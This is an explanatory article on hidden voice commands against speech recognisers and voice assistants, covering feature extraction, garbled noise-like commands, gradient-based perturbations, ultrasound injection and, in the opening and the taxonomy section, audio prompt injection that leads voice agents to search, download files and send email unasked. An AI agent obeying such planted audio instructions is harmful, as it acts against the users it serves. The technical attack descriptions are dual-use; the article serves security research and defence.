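# Hidden voice commands and adversarial attacks on speech recognition, from early demonstrations to audio-language models

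## How machines recognise speech and what counts as a hidden command

A hidden voice command is a sound that a machine transcribes or obeys while people nearby hear noise, music, other speech or nothing. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, made such commands from recordings that still sound ordinary apart from some added echo. Given these clips, commercial voice agents (language models that take in sound and can call tools) searched the web, downloaded files and sent email without any user asking them to.

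Most of the earlier research concerns a simpler machine, the speech recogniser, which turns sound into text. The earliest one mentioned in *Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) is Radio Rex, a celluloid toy dog from the 1920s. Sound energy at 500 Hz released a spring that moved the dog, and since 500 Hz is roughly the lowest resonance of the vowel in "Rex", the dog seemed to come when its owner called. Presumably any noise with enough energy at that frequency would have worked. Modern recognisers measure far more than one frequency, but they still respond to a set of measurements. A person listening to the same sound relies on other cues, and hidden commands exploit this difference.

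### From sound wave to action

A classic recogniser works in stages, and nearly every stage throws something away.

Sound is a rapid change in air pressure. In a microphone it bends a thin membrane, which changes a voltage. An amplifier enlarges the voltage, a low-pass filter removes frequencies above the range of hearing, and a converter samples what remains. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives 44,100 samples a second as the typical rate. Sampling can represent frequencies only up to half the sampling rate, which here is about 22 kHz. A single microphone records how the pressure changed but not what changed it, so a loudspeaker can deliver a command as well as a person can. An attacker can also use ultrasound, because the filter comes after the microphone and the amplifier. Their slight distortion can turn a suitably prepared ultrasound signal into one in the audible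 range before the filter can remove it.

Speech recognition software usually works with audio sampled 16,000 times a second (University of Toronto, 2026), which excludes everything above 8 kHz. People hear well beyond 8 kHz, so an attacker can add hiss above that frequency to distract a listener without it reaching the model. The software also drops stretches that are too quiet to be speech. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, in *Hidden Voice Commands*, call this filtering rudimentary because a sound that is not speech gets through if it is loud enough and in the right frequency range.

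Next the software cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, usually of about 20 milliseconds, and summarises each one. The standard summary in classic systems is a list of mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCC. Carlini and colleagues set out how CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, computes it from slices of 410 samples (26 milliseconds), with a new slice starting every 160 samples (10 milliseconds):

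1. Weaken the low frequencies, and fade the slice at both ends.
2. Apply a Fourier transform, which splits the slice into its component frequencies, and keep the squared size of the first 257 terms.
3. Add the 257 values up in 40 buckets and take the logarithm of each sum.
4. Apply a cosine transform to the 40 logarithms and keep the first 13 results.

The whole calculation fits in one line:

$$\text{MFCC}(x) = C \log\left(B\,\lVert Ax \rVert^2\right)$$

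Here $x$ is the slice. The matrix $A$ applies the fading and the Fourier transform, $B$ does the bucketing, and $C$ applies the cosine transform. The squaring and the logarithm apply to each number separately.

Squaring discards phase, the point in its cycle at which each frequency starts. Bucketing merges neighbouring frequencies, more coarsely at higher frequencies, because the buckets follow the mel scale, which approximates how people judge pitch. A frequency of $f$ hertz lies at $2595 \log_{10}(1 + f/700)$ mels, so the range from 4,000 to 8,000 Hz covers about 694 mels, while the range from 0 to 1,000 Hz covers 1,000. The last step smooths away fine detail in the spectrum. These steps reduce each slice of 410 samples to 13 numbers. Because slices overlap, only 160 samples in each are new, so the effective reduction is about twelve to one. Many different waveforms therefore share the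 same 13 numbers, and an attacker can search among them for one that people do not take for speech.

Newer recognisers discard less of the audio. Jurafsky and Martin describe how Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, takes 25-millisecond windows every 10 milliseconds. Systems of this type commonly stop after the logarithm and keep 80 or 128 values per window instead of 13. This representation still omits phase, though some other recent models start from the raw waveform.

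The acoustic model uses these features to give each slice a probability for every phoneme (a distinct unit of speech sound) or every letter. It has learned to ignore whatever does not help distinguish speech sounds, so it treats a noise as a "t" if the noise's features are close enough to those of a "t". The probabilities also change smoothly as the samples change, so an attacker who knows the model's parameters can compute whether to raise or lower each sample in a recording to make a chosen sound more likely. This set of directions is the gradient, and most attacks since 2017 depend on it.

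A decoder then turns the guesses for each slice into words. A second of speech fills about a hundred slices but contains far fewer letters, so the decoder merges repeats. For example, "ll-oo-c-kk" and "l-o-ccc-k" both become "lock", where the dash marks a slice without a letter. Merging discards timing, so shortening a speech sound to a third of its normal length mostly does not affect the decoder, though people would notice. Decoders also use dictionaries and word statistics to pull doubtful stretches towards likely words, which helps them recognise commands from an owner with a heavy cold or an attacker whose sound is only roughly right.

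The speech recogniser outputs a line of text, which the assistant matches to an action such as dialling a number or switching on airplane mode. The text does not show how strange the original sound was.

### Wake words and the open channel

Voice assistants act on commands only after they detect a wake word. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) lists the common ones: "Hey Siri", "Alexa", "Hey Google", "Hi Bixby" and "Cortana". Wake words are public, and every device of a given make responds to the same one, so they offer none of the protection of a password. Assistants can also activate by mistake. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Siri started up when somebody said "Are you serious?"

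Some assistants check who is speaking. When Zhang and colleagues tested them in 2017, Amazon's Echo accepted "Alexa" from anyone, while Siri accepted "Hey Siri" only from the person who had trained it. But the check covered only the wake word. Assistants typically passed the command that followed to a recogniser that accepted any voice, so an attacker who got past the wake-word check could give the command in any voice.

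An attacker has to touch a phone or break into it to type on it, but can speak to it just by making a sound nearby, even if it uses a wake word. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the sound could come from a loudspeaker at a public event or a popular online video, among other routes. The voice agents in the opening example are even more exposed, because the user gives them the recording and no wake word is needed.

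### What people hear

Humans can hear sounds from about 20 Hz to 20 kHz, though the upper limit in average adults is often closer to 15–17 kHz (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick, *The Audible Spectrum*, 2001). Whether a sound is inaudible therefore depends on the listener. Zhang and colleagues kept their attack above 20 kHz because children can still hear tones between 18 and 20 kHz.

A sound within the range of human hearing can still go unheard if a louder one covers it, an effect called masking. Someone who can just detect a faint scratching at 10 decibels in a quiet room may need it to reach 26 decibels when a vacuum cleaner is running, a rise of 16 decibels in the masking threshold. Masking is strongest when the two sounds are close in pitch, so a loud tone at 1,000 Hz easily hides a soft one at 1,100 Hz. A loud sound can also mask softer sounds in roughly the 20 milliseconds before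 it and the 100 milliseconds after it. MP3 compression uses masking to save space, and attackers can use it to decide where to put a perturbation.

Expectation also changes hearing. Sohoglu, Peelle and colleagues (2013), in *Top-Down Influences of Written Text on Perceived Clarity of Degraded Speech*, had 19 listeners rate the clarity of degraded words from 1 to 8. Reading the right word 0.8 seconds before hearing it raised the ratings, and reading a wrong word lowered them. The right word helped less when it came 0.8 seconds after the start of the sound. This effect, called priming, raised ratings even for speech so degraded that nobody could have understood it unaided. Rating a word's clarity is different from being able to repeat it, but the result is still a problem for research on hidden commands. A demonstration video that shows the command on screen before playing it will make the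 command seem clearer than a bystander would find it. Researchers are affected too, because they always know the text. Carlini and colleagues judged their garbled version of "call 911" to be unintelligible, then found that hired listeners had understood it in 246 of 260 transcriptions, a higher share than for the ungarbled recording. They blamed priming, and suggested that the phrase may also be so familiar to Americans that the listeners were primed before the study began.

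### Four kinds of attack

People use "hidden voice command" for several things that work quite differently and call for different defences.

Noise-like commands are audible as a hiss or a garble, and the attack succeeds if nobody who hears the sound recognises it as speech. The features that summarise each slice of audio discard some of the detail, so the attacker preserves what the features retain and distorts the rest.

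Some inaudible commands exploit the microphone rather than the recogniser's model. The microphone converts ultrasound, or in some experiments laser light, into the signal that a spoken command would have produced. The software then transcribes that signal correctly, so a more accurate model would not stop the attack.

An attacker can also start from a host clip, such as a song or a sentence of ordinary speech, and add a perturbation so small that people still hear the song or the sentence. The usual method is a search for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

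$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) + c\,\lVert \delta \rVert$$

where $x$ is the host clip, $f$ the recogniser and $y$ the text that the attacker wants. The term $\ell$ measures how far the output is from that text (for speech it is often a function called CTC loss), and $c$ sets the price of a louder perturbation. In this case the model really does make a mistake.

Instructions to a language model form another category, because an audio-language model produces an open-ended reply rather than a transcript. The same audio may be material for it to summarise or an instruction for it to follow. When the user supplies the audio to get forbidden output, the attack is a jailbreak, and the sound need not be hidden from anyone. When a third party plants the instruction in audio that somebody else will submit, the attack is an audio prompt injection. Chen and colleagues stress how little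 the third party controls. Earlier attacks on recognisers assumed control of the whole input, whereas an injected clip has to work alongside a request that the attacker has never seen. Their own clips fit two of these categories, because they use small changes to a host clip to carry an instruction to a language model.

### Questions to ask of any attack

How much an attack matters depends on the conditions under which it works, which headlines tend to leave out. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), sorts attacks by a set of questions that are still useful.

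Attacks are classified by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's parameters. A black-box attacker can only send sounds in and see what comes out, so it matters how many tries the system permits and whether it returns a single transcript or also its probabilities (say, 90% for "lock" and 7% for "look"). The survey adds a grey-box case for partial knowledge and a no-box case for someone who cannot test at all, such as a caller whose conversations a surveillance system transcribes. The makers of commercial assistants keep their models secret, so a white-box attack threatens those assistants only if it transfers from another model. In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues found that gradient-based attacks almost never transferred, even between two copies of one design trained separately on the same data, though later work partly changes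 that conclusion.

An attack can reach a speech recogniser as an audio file, over the air or through a telephone line. Feeding in a file preserves every sample. Playing the sound over the air adds echo, background noise and distortion from the particular loudspeaker and microphone, while a telephone line adds compression and lost data. An attack that works only as a file does not threaten a smart speaker, but it may threaten a service that accepts uploads.

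The survey also classifies attacks by what people hear, as inaudible, noisy or clean, where a clean clip sounds like innocent audio. Finally, attacks can be targeted or untargeted. A targeted attacker wants the system to transcribe "lock" as a chosen word, such as "open". An untargeted attacker accepts any output except "lock", which is much easier to achieve and may be all that a person evading surveillance needs. Targeted attacks also vary in difficulty, and changing "lock" to "clock" is probably easier than changing it to "open".

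### Three measures

The success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts. Carlini and colleagues played a garbled "OK Google" to phones 40 times and the phones accepted it 38 times, a rate of 95%. What counts as an attempt varies. The same researchers report 82 successes in 100 for a stronger attack, but they played one finished sound file 100 times, so the figure measures how reliably that file worked and is weak evidence of how often the method produces a working file. What counts as success also varies. Chen and colleagues count separately whether the model produced the planted text and whether the intended action followed. For one two-step task on Mistral's Voxtral-Mini, the rates were 89% and 59%, largely because the model often asked the user to confirm before it sent an email.

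Word error rate measures how far a transcript is from a reference text:

$$\text{WER} = 100 \times \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{deletions} + \text{insertions}}{\text{words in the reference}}$$

If the reference is "turn on airplane mode" and the recogniser returns "turn on a plain mode", it has substituted one word and inserted another. That is two errors against a four-word reference, an error rate of 50%. An untargeted attacker wants a high error rate measured against what the speaker really said, while a targeted attacker wants a rate of zero measured against the planted sentence. Recognisers also make errors when no one is attacking them. Jurafsky and Martin give rates from around 2023–24 of 1.4% on clearly read audiobooks and 25.5% on dinner-party conversation recorded by distant microphones, so the same rise in errors can be obvious in one setting and seem normal in another.

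The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of two sounds in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

Every 10 decibels is a factor of ten in power. The literature uses the signal-to-noise ratio in two ways that are easy to confuse. In the phone tests by Carlini and colleagues, the signal was the command and the noise was the room. The command was at 88 decibels and the room at 73, a ratio of 15 decibels, so the command carried about 32 times the power of the background. For a perturbation, the signal is the clip and the noise is whatever the attacker changed, so a higher ratio means a better-hidden attack. Chen and colleagues report about 29 decibels for speech clips, which means the clip has roughly 850 times the power of the change. But they measured the change against a version of the clip with natural echo already added, so the echo does not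 count and the distance from the original recording is larger than 29 decibels suggests. The ratio also does not account for masking. Two perturbations with the same ratio can sound completely different if one lies under a loud vowel and the other falls in the silence between words.

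## 2014–2016: The first commands disguised as noise

The first researchers to attack phones by voice used undisguised commands. In *Your Voice Assistant is Mine*, Diao, Liu and colleagues (2014) presented an Android app that brought Google's voice assistant to the foreground and then played a recording such as "call number 1234 5678" through the phone's own loudspeaker. The microphone picked up the recording and the assistant dialled. If the assistant asked for confirmation, the app played "OK". The app needed no permissions, because Android required one for placing a call but not for playing a sound. It could even dial from a phone locked with a password, because Google's software allowed voice dialling on a locked phone for people with a Bluetooth headset but did not properly check for one.

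Anyone in the room could have understood these commands, so the attack depended on timing. The app could judge whether the phone was unused by reading the light sensor and accelerometer, which also required no permission. Diao and colleagues suggested playing the commands at three in the morning, at a volume below about 55 decibels, the level at which noise usually starts to wake people.

Jang, Song and colleagues (2014), in *A11y Attacks*, found similar problems in accessibility features, which let people with disabilities operate a device by speech or other means. They described 12 attacks on Android, iOS, Windows and Ubuntu Linux, according to MIT Technology Review's *Computers Could Talk Themselves into Giving Up Secrets* (2014). In one, malware ran commands by playing speech to Windows Speech Recognition. Their slides trace such problems to the assumption that "input comes from the user".

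Lopes Esteves and Kasmi (2015), two researchers at ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, sent voice commands to a phone by radio instead of sound. In *Injection de commandes vocales sur ordiphone*, they used the cable of a plugged-in headset as an antenna. They transmitted a radio wave at 103 MHz and varied its strength in step with a recorded voice. The wave induced a small voltage in the cable, and the phone's audio circuits recovered the voice from it as if somebody had spoken into the microphone. If the assistant was not already listening, another radio signal activated it by imitating a long press of the headset's button. The field around the phone had to reach 25 to 30 volts per metre, which the researchers equate with the top of the reference levels recommended for protecting health. In a follow-up, *Remote and Silent Voice Command Injection on a Smartphone through Conducted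 IEMI*, they sent commands through the power network or a USB cable instead.

### Keeping only what the machine needs

These attacks required malware on the phone or a cable plugged into it. In *Cocaine Noodles* (2015), Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues looked for a command that an attacker could play openly from any loudspeaker. In their example, a passenger in a lift hears an odd noise from the ceiling, while the phone in the passenger's pocket recognises a command to text a premium-rate number or open a web page carrying malware. The title comes from an observation, already circulating online, that Google's assistant often mistook "cocaine noodles" for "OK Google".

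Their method starts with an ordinary recording of the command. A program computes the recording's MFCC features, then reverses the calculation to produce a new sound, using noise to fill in what the features leave out. The new sound lacks some of the cues people rely on to understand speech, but a speech recogniser that computes its own features from it gets roughly the same numbers as it would from the original.

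The attacker can choose how much to throw away by changing the length of the slices, the spacing between them, the number of frequency bands and the number of coefficients. Since a commercial recogniser's own settings are secret, finding a good combination takes trial and error:

1. Garble the command with one combination of settings.
2. Submit the result to the recogniser. If the transcript is wrong, go back and keep more detail.
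3. If the transcript is right, have a person listen. If the command is too easy to understand, go back and keep less detail.
4. Stop when a sound passes both checks.

All of this happens before the attack, so the victim hears only the finished sound. Vaidya and colleagues used Google's recognition service for the machine check. Two of them then listened to about 500 candidates each and kept 105 between them. They narrowed these down using workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and preferred the sounds the workers found hard to understand.

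The researchers played the surviving sounds to a Samsung phone from loudspeakers 30 centimetres away in a quiet room, and every one triggered its command. This result is weaker than it may seem because they had already chosen only sounds that Google's software could recognise.

In the listening test, more than 95% of listeners transcribed the clear "OK Google" perfectly. For the garbled version, the median transcript contained as many errors as the phrase has speech sounds. People wrote "cookie crumble", "hockey cocoa" and "we're equal all", though a few did write "OK Google". A garbled "show facebook.com" became "The swamp has woken back up". Listeners understood longer commands better. Many got most of the digits of a garbled phone number, and many recognised "send text to" followed by a number, probably because each part of such a command helps a listener guess the rest. Most of the answers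 were attempts at words. This does not prove that people heard speech, because the instructions asked for a best guess, but the sounds were evidently closer to garbled speech than to a hiss.

### A noisier room and a command that went wrong

In 2016 Carlini and colleagues, a group that included Vaidya's team, repeated the method under harder conditions. They played the commands from loudspeakers about three metres from an Android phone and an iPhone, both running Google's recogniser. Background noise played from the ceiling, using recordings of a casino, a classroom, a shopping mall and applause. The phones failed to detect speech from more than 3.5 metres away, or when the command was less than 5 decibels above the background. The counts below are for a command 15 decibels above the background.

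| Command | Phones, clear version | Phones, garbled version | Listeners, clear version | Listeners, garbled version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 36 of 40 (90%) | 38 of 40 (95%) | 356 of 400 (89%) | 86 of 376 (22.9%) |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 30 of 40 (75%) | 18 of 40 (45%) | 315 of 456 (69%) | 109 of 444 (24.5%) |
| "Call 911" | 36 of 40 (90%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 283 of 324 (87%) | 246 of 260 (94.6%) |

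Garbling "OK Google" worked as intended, cutting human understanding to about a quarter of its former level without reducing machine recognition. Garbling "Turn on airplane mode" was only partly successful, because it made the command harder for phones to recognize as well as for people to understand.

Garbling "Call 911" made it harder for phones to recognise and slightly easier for listeners to understand, the opposite of the intended result. The weak point was the researchers' own judgement of how garbled the command sounded. Carlini and colleagues blamed priming, but already knowing the words should have made the command seem clearer to them than it was, not more garbled. Repeated tests with outside listeners would have exposed the mistake, and they point out that any attacker could run such tests.

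This one command also distorts the average. Over all three, listeners understood 41% of the garbled versions. Without "call 911" the figure is 24%.

The listener figures depend on what counts as understanding. Four of the researchers judged whether each transcript meant the same as the command, without knowing which version the worker had heard, so "activate airplane functionality" counted as understood. They also ran a mechanical check that counted a listener as successful if at least half of the speech sounds were right. Its results were similar to the researchers' own for "OK Google" (24%) and "call 911" (95%), but it gave 47% for "turn on airplane mode", nearly double their figure. Carlini and colleagues say that the two measures largely agree, but the gap for this command matters if a fragment such as "airplane" is enough to alert the phone's owner.

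### Building a command from the recogniser's own states

The garbling method can only degrade a real recording, and some of the sound it preserves for the recogniser also helps people understand the command. An attacker who knows the recogniser's parameters does not need the recording. Carlini and colleagues tried this white-box attack on CMU Sphinx, the open-source recogniser whose feature calculation the previous section described.

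The first version of the white-box attack searched for a sound whose MFCC features matched those of a spoken command, but it was no better than the black-box attack. The improved version started from the text of the command and directly targeted the internal states that Sphinx uses to represent speech.

Sphinx divides each phoneme into a beginning, a middle and an end state. For each state it stores eight typical patterns of features, each with a centre and a spread. It compares these patterns with 39 numbers per slice: the 13 MFCC values, the rate at which they are changing, and the rate at which that rate is changing. If $x_i$ stands for the 13 values of slice $i$, the 39 numbers are

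$$y_i = \big(x_i,\;\; x_{i+2}-x_{i-2},\;\; (x_{i+3}-x_{i-1})-(x_{i+1}-x_{i-3})\big)$$

The attacker wants $y_i$ to lie close to the centre $\mu_i$ of one of the eight patterns, relative to its spread $\sigma_i$. Apart from a fixed weight for each pattern, this means making the following sum small:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{39} \frac{(y_i^j-\mu_i^j)^2}{\sigma_i^j}$$

The formula for $y_i$ includes slices up to three places away on either side, so the attacker cannot choose each slice independently. The algorithm therefore builds the sound one slice at a time. It tries all eight patterns for the state it needs and uses least squares to find the 13 values that match best. It then searches for audio samples that produce those values. Because slices overlap, it can choose only the 160 new samples in each. The search often misses slightly, so the algorithm plans the next slice using the values it actually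 reached.

Sphinx keeps only the 100 most promising partial transcripts as it processes audio, and working in order also helps keep the right one among them. If it drops out halfway through, the sound is useless, even if it would have matched the command perfectly by the end.

Any of the eight patterns works for a given state, so the result need not resemble any particular recording. To make the commands even harder for people to understand, the researchers shortened the phonemes. A phoneme in ordinary speech might last a dozen slices. They aimed for four, one more than the minimum, and added slices only where Sphinx failed to recognise a word. "Okay google, take a picture" took 101 slices, or about one second. After these adjustments, Sphinx correctly recognised over 90% of the generated phrases when given them as files.

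The same files failed when played through a loudspeaker. The search tended to produce sharp spikes in the waveform, which a loudspeaker's membrane cannot move fast enough to reproduce. Penalising spikes helped, but not enough. The researchers then played and recorded many sounds and fitted a model to predict how the loudspeaker and microphone would change the features, but that was not enough either. They finally succeeded by testing sounds through the loudspeaker during the search. The program played a candidate slice, recorded it, measured how far the recorded features were from the target and shifted the target to compensate. It did this 50 times for each slice and kept the best attempt.

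This took 32 hours for "okay google, take a picture", without human help. Sphinx recognised the finished file in 82 of 100 plays. The loudspeaker stood half a metre from the microphone in a large room with little echo and almost no background noise. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker can reuse the file indefinitely on that loudspeaker, but they do not report trying it on another. The command began with "okay google", but the recogniser was Sphinx, so the experiment did not show that the sound would work on Google's assistant. Noise-like attacks on commercial services came later. The 2016 paper also proposed several defences, but most testing of defences came later too.

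Listeners understood almost none of these sounds. The researchers judged that 1 of 377 transcriptions had the right meaning, compared with 230 of 310 for normal human speech. No worker got more than half the words right, and three quarters of the transcriptions shared no word with the command. The mechanical check again gave a higher count, with at least half the speech sounds correct in 37 of the 377.

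In a further test, workers transcribed a recording in which a hidden command came between two phrases spoken by a person. Only 24% of them tried to transcribe the command. Carlini and colleagues concluded that most workers did not believe it was speech, but some may have recognized it as speech and found it too garbled to write down.

### What listeners can tell when asked differently

Lepori and Firestone (2022), in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, tested this conclusion with methods from the psychology of perception. Writing down an unfamiliar sound is hard, and people often know more about what they have heard than they can report. Lepori and Firestone therefore asked listeners to choose between two options, so that guessing would be right half the time. They ran five experiments, each with 100 different people, and preregistered their hypotheses and analyses.

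They made new sounds with the white-box code, which Carlini had shared, and left out the correction for loudspeakers. Most of the phrases were familiar sayings and quotations, such as "laughter is the best medicine". They first ran a separate test to check that the new sounds were as hard to transcribe as the old ones. Listeners who heard each sound once transcribed 0.6% of them correctly, and listeners who could replay them freely got none right. For clear computer-generated speech, the figures were 97% and 99.1%.

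The same kind of sound gave very different results when listeners only had to choose:

| Experiment | Task | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick which of two clips contains English, when one is the other played backwards | 70.6% |
| 2 | Label a single clip as speech or not speech | 62.2% |
| 3 | Pick the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| 4 | The same, with the options shown only after the clip has finished | 67.8% |
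| 5 | Pick the answer to a spoken sum, such as "six minus two" | 64.6% |

All five results are clearly above chance. On average, 77% of participants passed the checks on attention and sound quality, and the results stayed significant when the researchers included everyone. The checks excluded the most people from the first experiment, and a repeat with clearer instructions gave a lower result, 63.8%. Lepori and Firestone also ran this experiment with the five clips that Carlini and colleagues had published, and 83 listeners were right 68.9% of the time. This extra test is useful because, for their own clips, Lepori and Firestone relied on the model of Sphinx built into the code and report no separate test of whether Sphinx recognised the clips.

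Listeners could do the first two experiments without understanding anything. Natural sounds tend to start sharply and fade slowly, so a reversed clip may sound wrong even to somebody who cannot pick out a word. The missing-word experiments require some understanding, though one word can be enough. A listener who catches only "crying" in "it is no use crying over spilled" can choose "milk" over "medicine". These experiments also used only the 20 phrases that people had classified most accurately in the second experiment, so their results probably overstate how well listeners would do on an average clip.

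The fourth experiment tested whether the answer options had primed listeners. In the third experiment, seeing "medicine" on the screen might have helped a listener hear "laughter is the best" when replaying the clip. Lepori and Firestone now showed the options only after the clip had ended, and separately analyzed trials in which the listener played it only once. Accuracy on those trials was 69.8%, so hints from the options do not explain the result.

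The sums were meant to require listeners to understand nearly every word. Someone who caught only "minus" could still do better than chance by choosing the smaller answer, so the researchers also looked at the trials where this strategy would fail. Listeners got 67.8% of them right, which Lepori and Firestone take as evidence that people could understand whole phrases. It is good evidence that they heard the digits, but hearing the operation may have mattered less. Someone who heard only "six" and "two" would know that the answer was eight or four, and usually only one of those would be on the screen.

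The scores also fall some way short of full understanding. If listeners either knew the answer to a sum or guessed at random, 64.6% correct would mean they knew it about 29% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real listeners also have hunches, but it explains how they can score well over 60% on one test and almost nothing on another with the same kind of sound.

These experiments contradict the claim that people hear only meaningless noise. This matters for security because a phone's owner may look at the screen after merely recognising that a strange sound contains speech, and catching "911" would reveal most of the command. Assistants also respond to a fairly small set of phrases, so an owner who suspects an attack can guess the command, much as the listeners did with the sums.

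Lepori and Firestone's own transcription test confirms the narrower claim that people cannot say what the command is. Their participants also had advantages that a passenger in a lift would lack. They knew the sounds hid English messages, they were listening for them, and they chose between two options. None of the five experiments measured how often an unsuspecting person notices such a sound while doing something else, or reacts before the phone has carried out the command. Carlini's test, which placed the hidden command between two spoken phrases, comes somewhat closer. About three quarters of the workers left the command out of their transcriptions, even though they were paid to transcribe what they heard.

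## Since 2017: Commands carried by ultrasound, laser light and vibration

People could hear the garbled commands of 2015 and 2016, so an attacker had to hope that nobody recognised them as speech. In 2017 two groups developed commands that were meant to be inaudible. Zhang and colleagues at Zhejiang University called their method DolphinAttack, and Song and Mittal (2017) at Princeton developed the same idea in *Inaudible Voice Commands*. Both groups played commands at frequencies above 20 kHz, which the microphones in ordinary phones and smart speakers turned back into speech.

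### How ultrasound becomes speech inside a microphone

A perfect microphone would produce a voltage exactly proportional to the sound pressure. Real microphones and their amplifiers add a little distortion, which is roughly proportional to the square of the sound:

$$\text{output} = A\,s + B\,s^2$$

Here $s$ is the incoming sound, $A$ is the ordinary amplification and $B$ is the strength of the distortion, normally too small to notice. Squaring creates frequencies that were not in the original sound. If tones of 25 kHz and 30 kHz arrive together, the squared term contains their difference, 5 kHz, which is within the range of human hearing.

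To send a whole command, the attacker varies the strength of a carrier wave in step with a recorded voice $v(t)$, as an AM radio station does:

$$s = (1 + v(t))\cos(2\pi f t)$$

Since $\cos^2 x = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \cos 2x)$, the squared term becomes

$$B\,s^2 = \frac{B}{2}\big(1 + 2v + v^2\big) + \frac{B}{2}(1+v)^2\cos(4\pi f t)$$

The last part lies around twice the carrier frequency. The low-pass filter removes it, along with the $A\,s$ term around the carrier frequency, leaving a constant, the command $v$ and its square.

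Suppose the "voice" is a 1 kHz tone at full strength, $v = \cos(2\pi \cdot 1000\,t)$, on a 25 kHz carrier wave:

| Part of the output | Frequencies | After the low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|
| $A\,s$ | 24, 25 and 26 kHz | Removed |
| $B\,s^2$, around twice the carrier | 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52 kHz | Removed |
| $B\,s^2$, constant part | 0 | A steady offset of $0.75B$ |
| $B\,s^2$, from $2v$ | 1 kHz | Kept, with amplitude $B$ |
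| $B\,s^2$, from $v^2$ | 2 kHz | Kept, with amplitude $0.25B$ |

The recording therefore contains the original tone plus a distortion at 2 kHz that is a quarter as strong. If the attacker varies the carrier wave less, both get weaker, but the distortion weakens faster.

The strength of the recovered command depends on the square of the sound pressure, so halving the pressure cuts the command's strength to a quarter. The attack therefore needs very loud ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues measured 125 decibels at 10 centimetres from their loudspeaker, which nobody in the room could hear.

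Their measurements confirmed the basic effect, but real devices distort sound in more complicated ways than the formula suggests. A Nexus 7 tablet recorded a 400 Hz test tone with extra tones at 800 and 1,200 Hz. At the lowest carrier frequencies these were stronger than the test tone itself, which the square term alone cannot explain. The researchers also compared the MFCC features of a spoken "Hey" with those of the original recording, using a distortion score on which recognisers usually cope with anything below 8. The word scored 3.1 when played aloud and 7.6, just under that limit, when sent by ultrasound.

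### DolphinAttack's range

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models of phone, tablet, computer, watch, smart speaker and car, running seven speech recognition systems that included Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Cortana. In their main setup, a phone supplied the voice, a laboratory signal generator put it on the carrier wave, and an amplifier and wide-band ultrasonic loudspeaker played it. They counted a command as successful only if the device transcribed every word correctly. They measured the distances below in an office with about 55 decibels of background noise. For the command column, they first activated the assistant by hand.

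| Device | Assistant | Maximum range, command | Maximum range, wake word |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | Siri | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | Alexa | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | Siri | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Nexus 7 | Google Now | 88 cm | 87 cm |
| ThinkPad T440p | Cortana | 58 cm | 8 cm |
| Galaxy S6 Edge | S Voice | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | Siri | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Audi Q3 | Built-in | 10 cm | Not applicable |
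| iPhone 6 Plus | Siri | Failed | 2 cm |

On about half of the devices, commands either failed or worked only within 30 centimetres, so the maximum of 1.75 metres is unrepresentative. Siri's range varied from a few centimetres to nearly two metres across device models, which supports the researchers' view that the audio hardware matters more than the recogniser. Even two iPhones of the same model had different ranges, 30 and 21 centimetres.

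In demonstrations, silent commands made an iPhone start a FaceTime video call, switched a phone to airplane mode, played music on an Echo and changed the destination in the Audi's navigation system. To get past Siri's check on the owner's voice, an attacker needed either a voice that happened to pass or a recording of the owner. The researchers trained Siri on one synthetic voice and tried "Hey Siri" in 89 others, of which 35 worked. They also built a working "Hey Siri" by joining pieces of the words "he", "cake", "city" and "carry". Both tests used only synthetic voices, so they are weak evidence of how well the check would protect a real owner.

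Background noise reduced the success rate, especially for longer commands. "Turn on airplane mode" worked on an Apple Watch every time at office noise levels, 80% of the time with café noise and 30% with street noise. A portable version, made from a phone and less than $3 worth of other parts, had a range of up to 27 centimetres.

Song and Mittal achieved a longer range with a hi-fi amplifier and a tweeter. In a closed meeting room, they played one command 50 times for each device. The command worked all 50 times on an Android phone 3 metres away and 40 times on an Amazon Echo 2 metres away. They blamed the Echo's shorter range on the plastic covering its microphone.

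They also found that raising the loudspeaker's input power from 9.2 to 23.7 watts, a factor of 2.6, extended the range on the phone from 2.22 to 3.54 metres, a factor of 1.6. The range grew roughly with the square root of the power, as expected if sound pressure is inversely proportional to distance. At that rate, reaching ten times as far would take a hundred times the power, which would make the attack audible.

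### Range against audibility

A loudspeaker also has an amplifier and a membrane, which distort loud ultrasound much as a microphone's do. With enough power, the loudspeaker itself produces an audible copy of the command. *Inaudible Voice Commands* by Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), which has the same main title as the Princeton paper, describes Song and Mittal's attack as already partly audible at its longer range.

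Roy and colleagues avoided this by splitting the signal between loudspeakers. Suppose one loudspeaker plays only the carrier wave, $\cos(2\pi f t)$, and a second plays only the modulated voice, $v\cos(2\pi f t)$. Squaring the first signal leaves a constant, which is silent, and squaring the second leaves $v^2/2$. Neither loudspeaker produces the command, $v$, which appears only when the microphone squares the sum of the two signals.

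The $v^2$ leak remains, and people can hear it as a garbled sound. Roy and colleagues therefore cut the voice into narrow frequency bands and played each band on separate loudspeakers, so that each one leaked only the square of its own band. According to their analysis this makes the leak weaker and concentrates it at very low frequencies, where human hearing is poor. To choose the boundaries $f_1, \dots, f_{N-1}$ between the bands, they solved

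$$\max_{f_1,\dots,f_{N-1}} \; \min_{f}\, \big[\,T(f) - L(f)\,\big]$$

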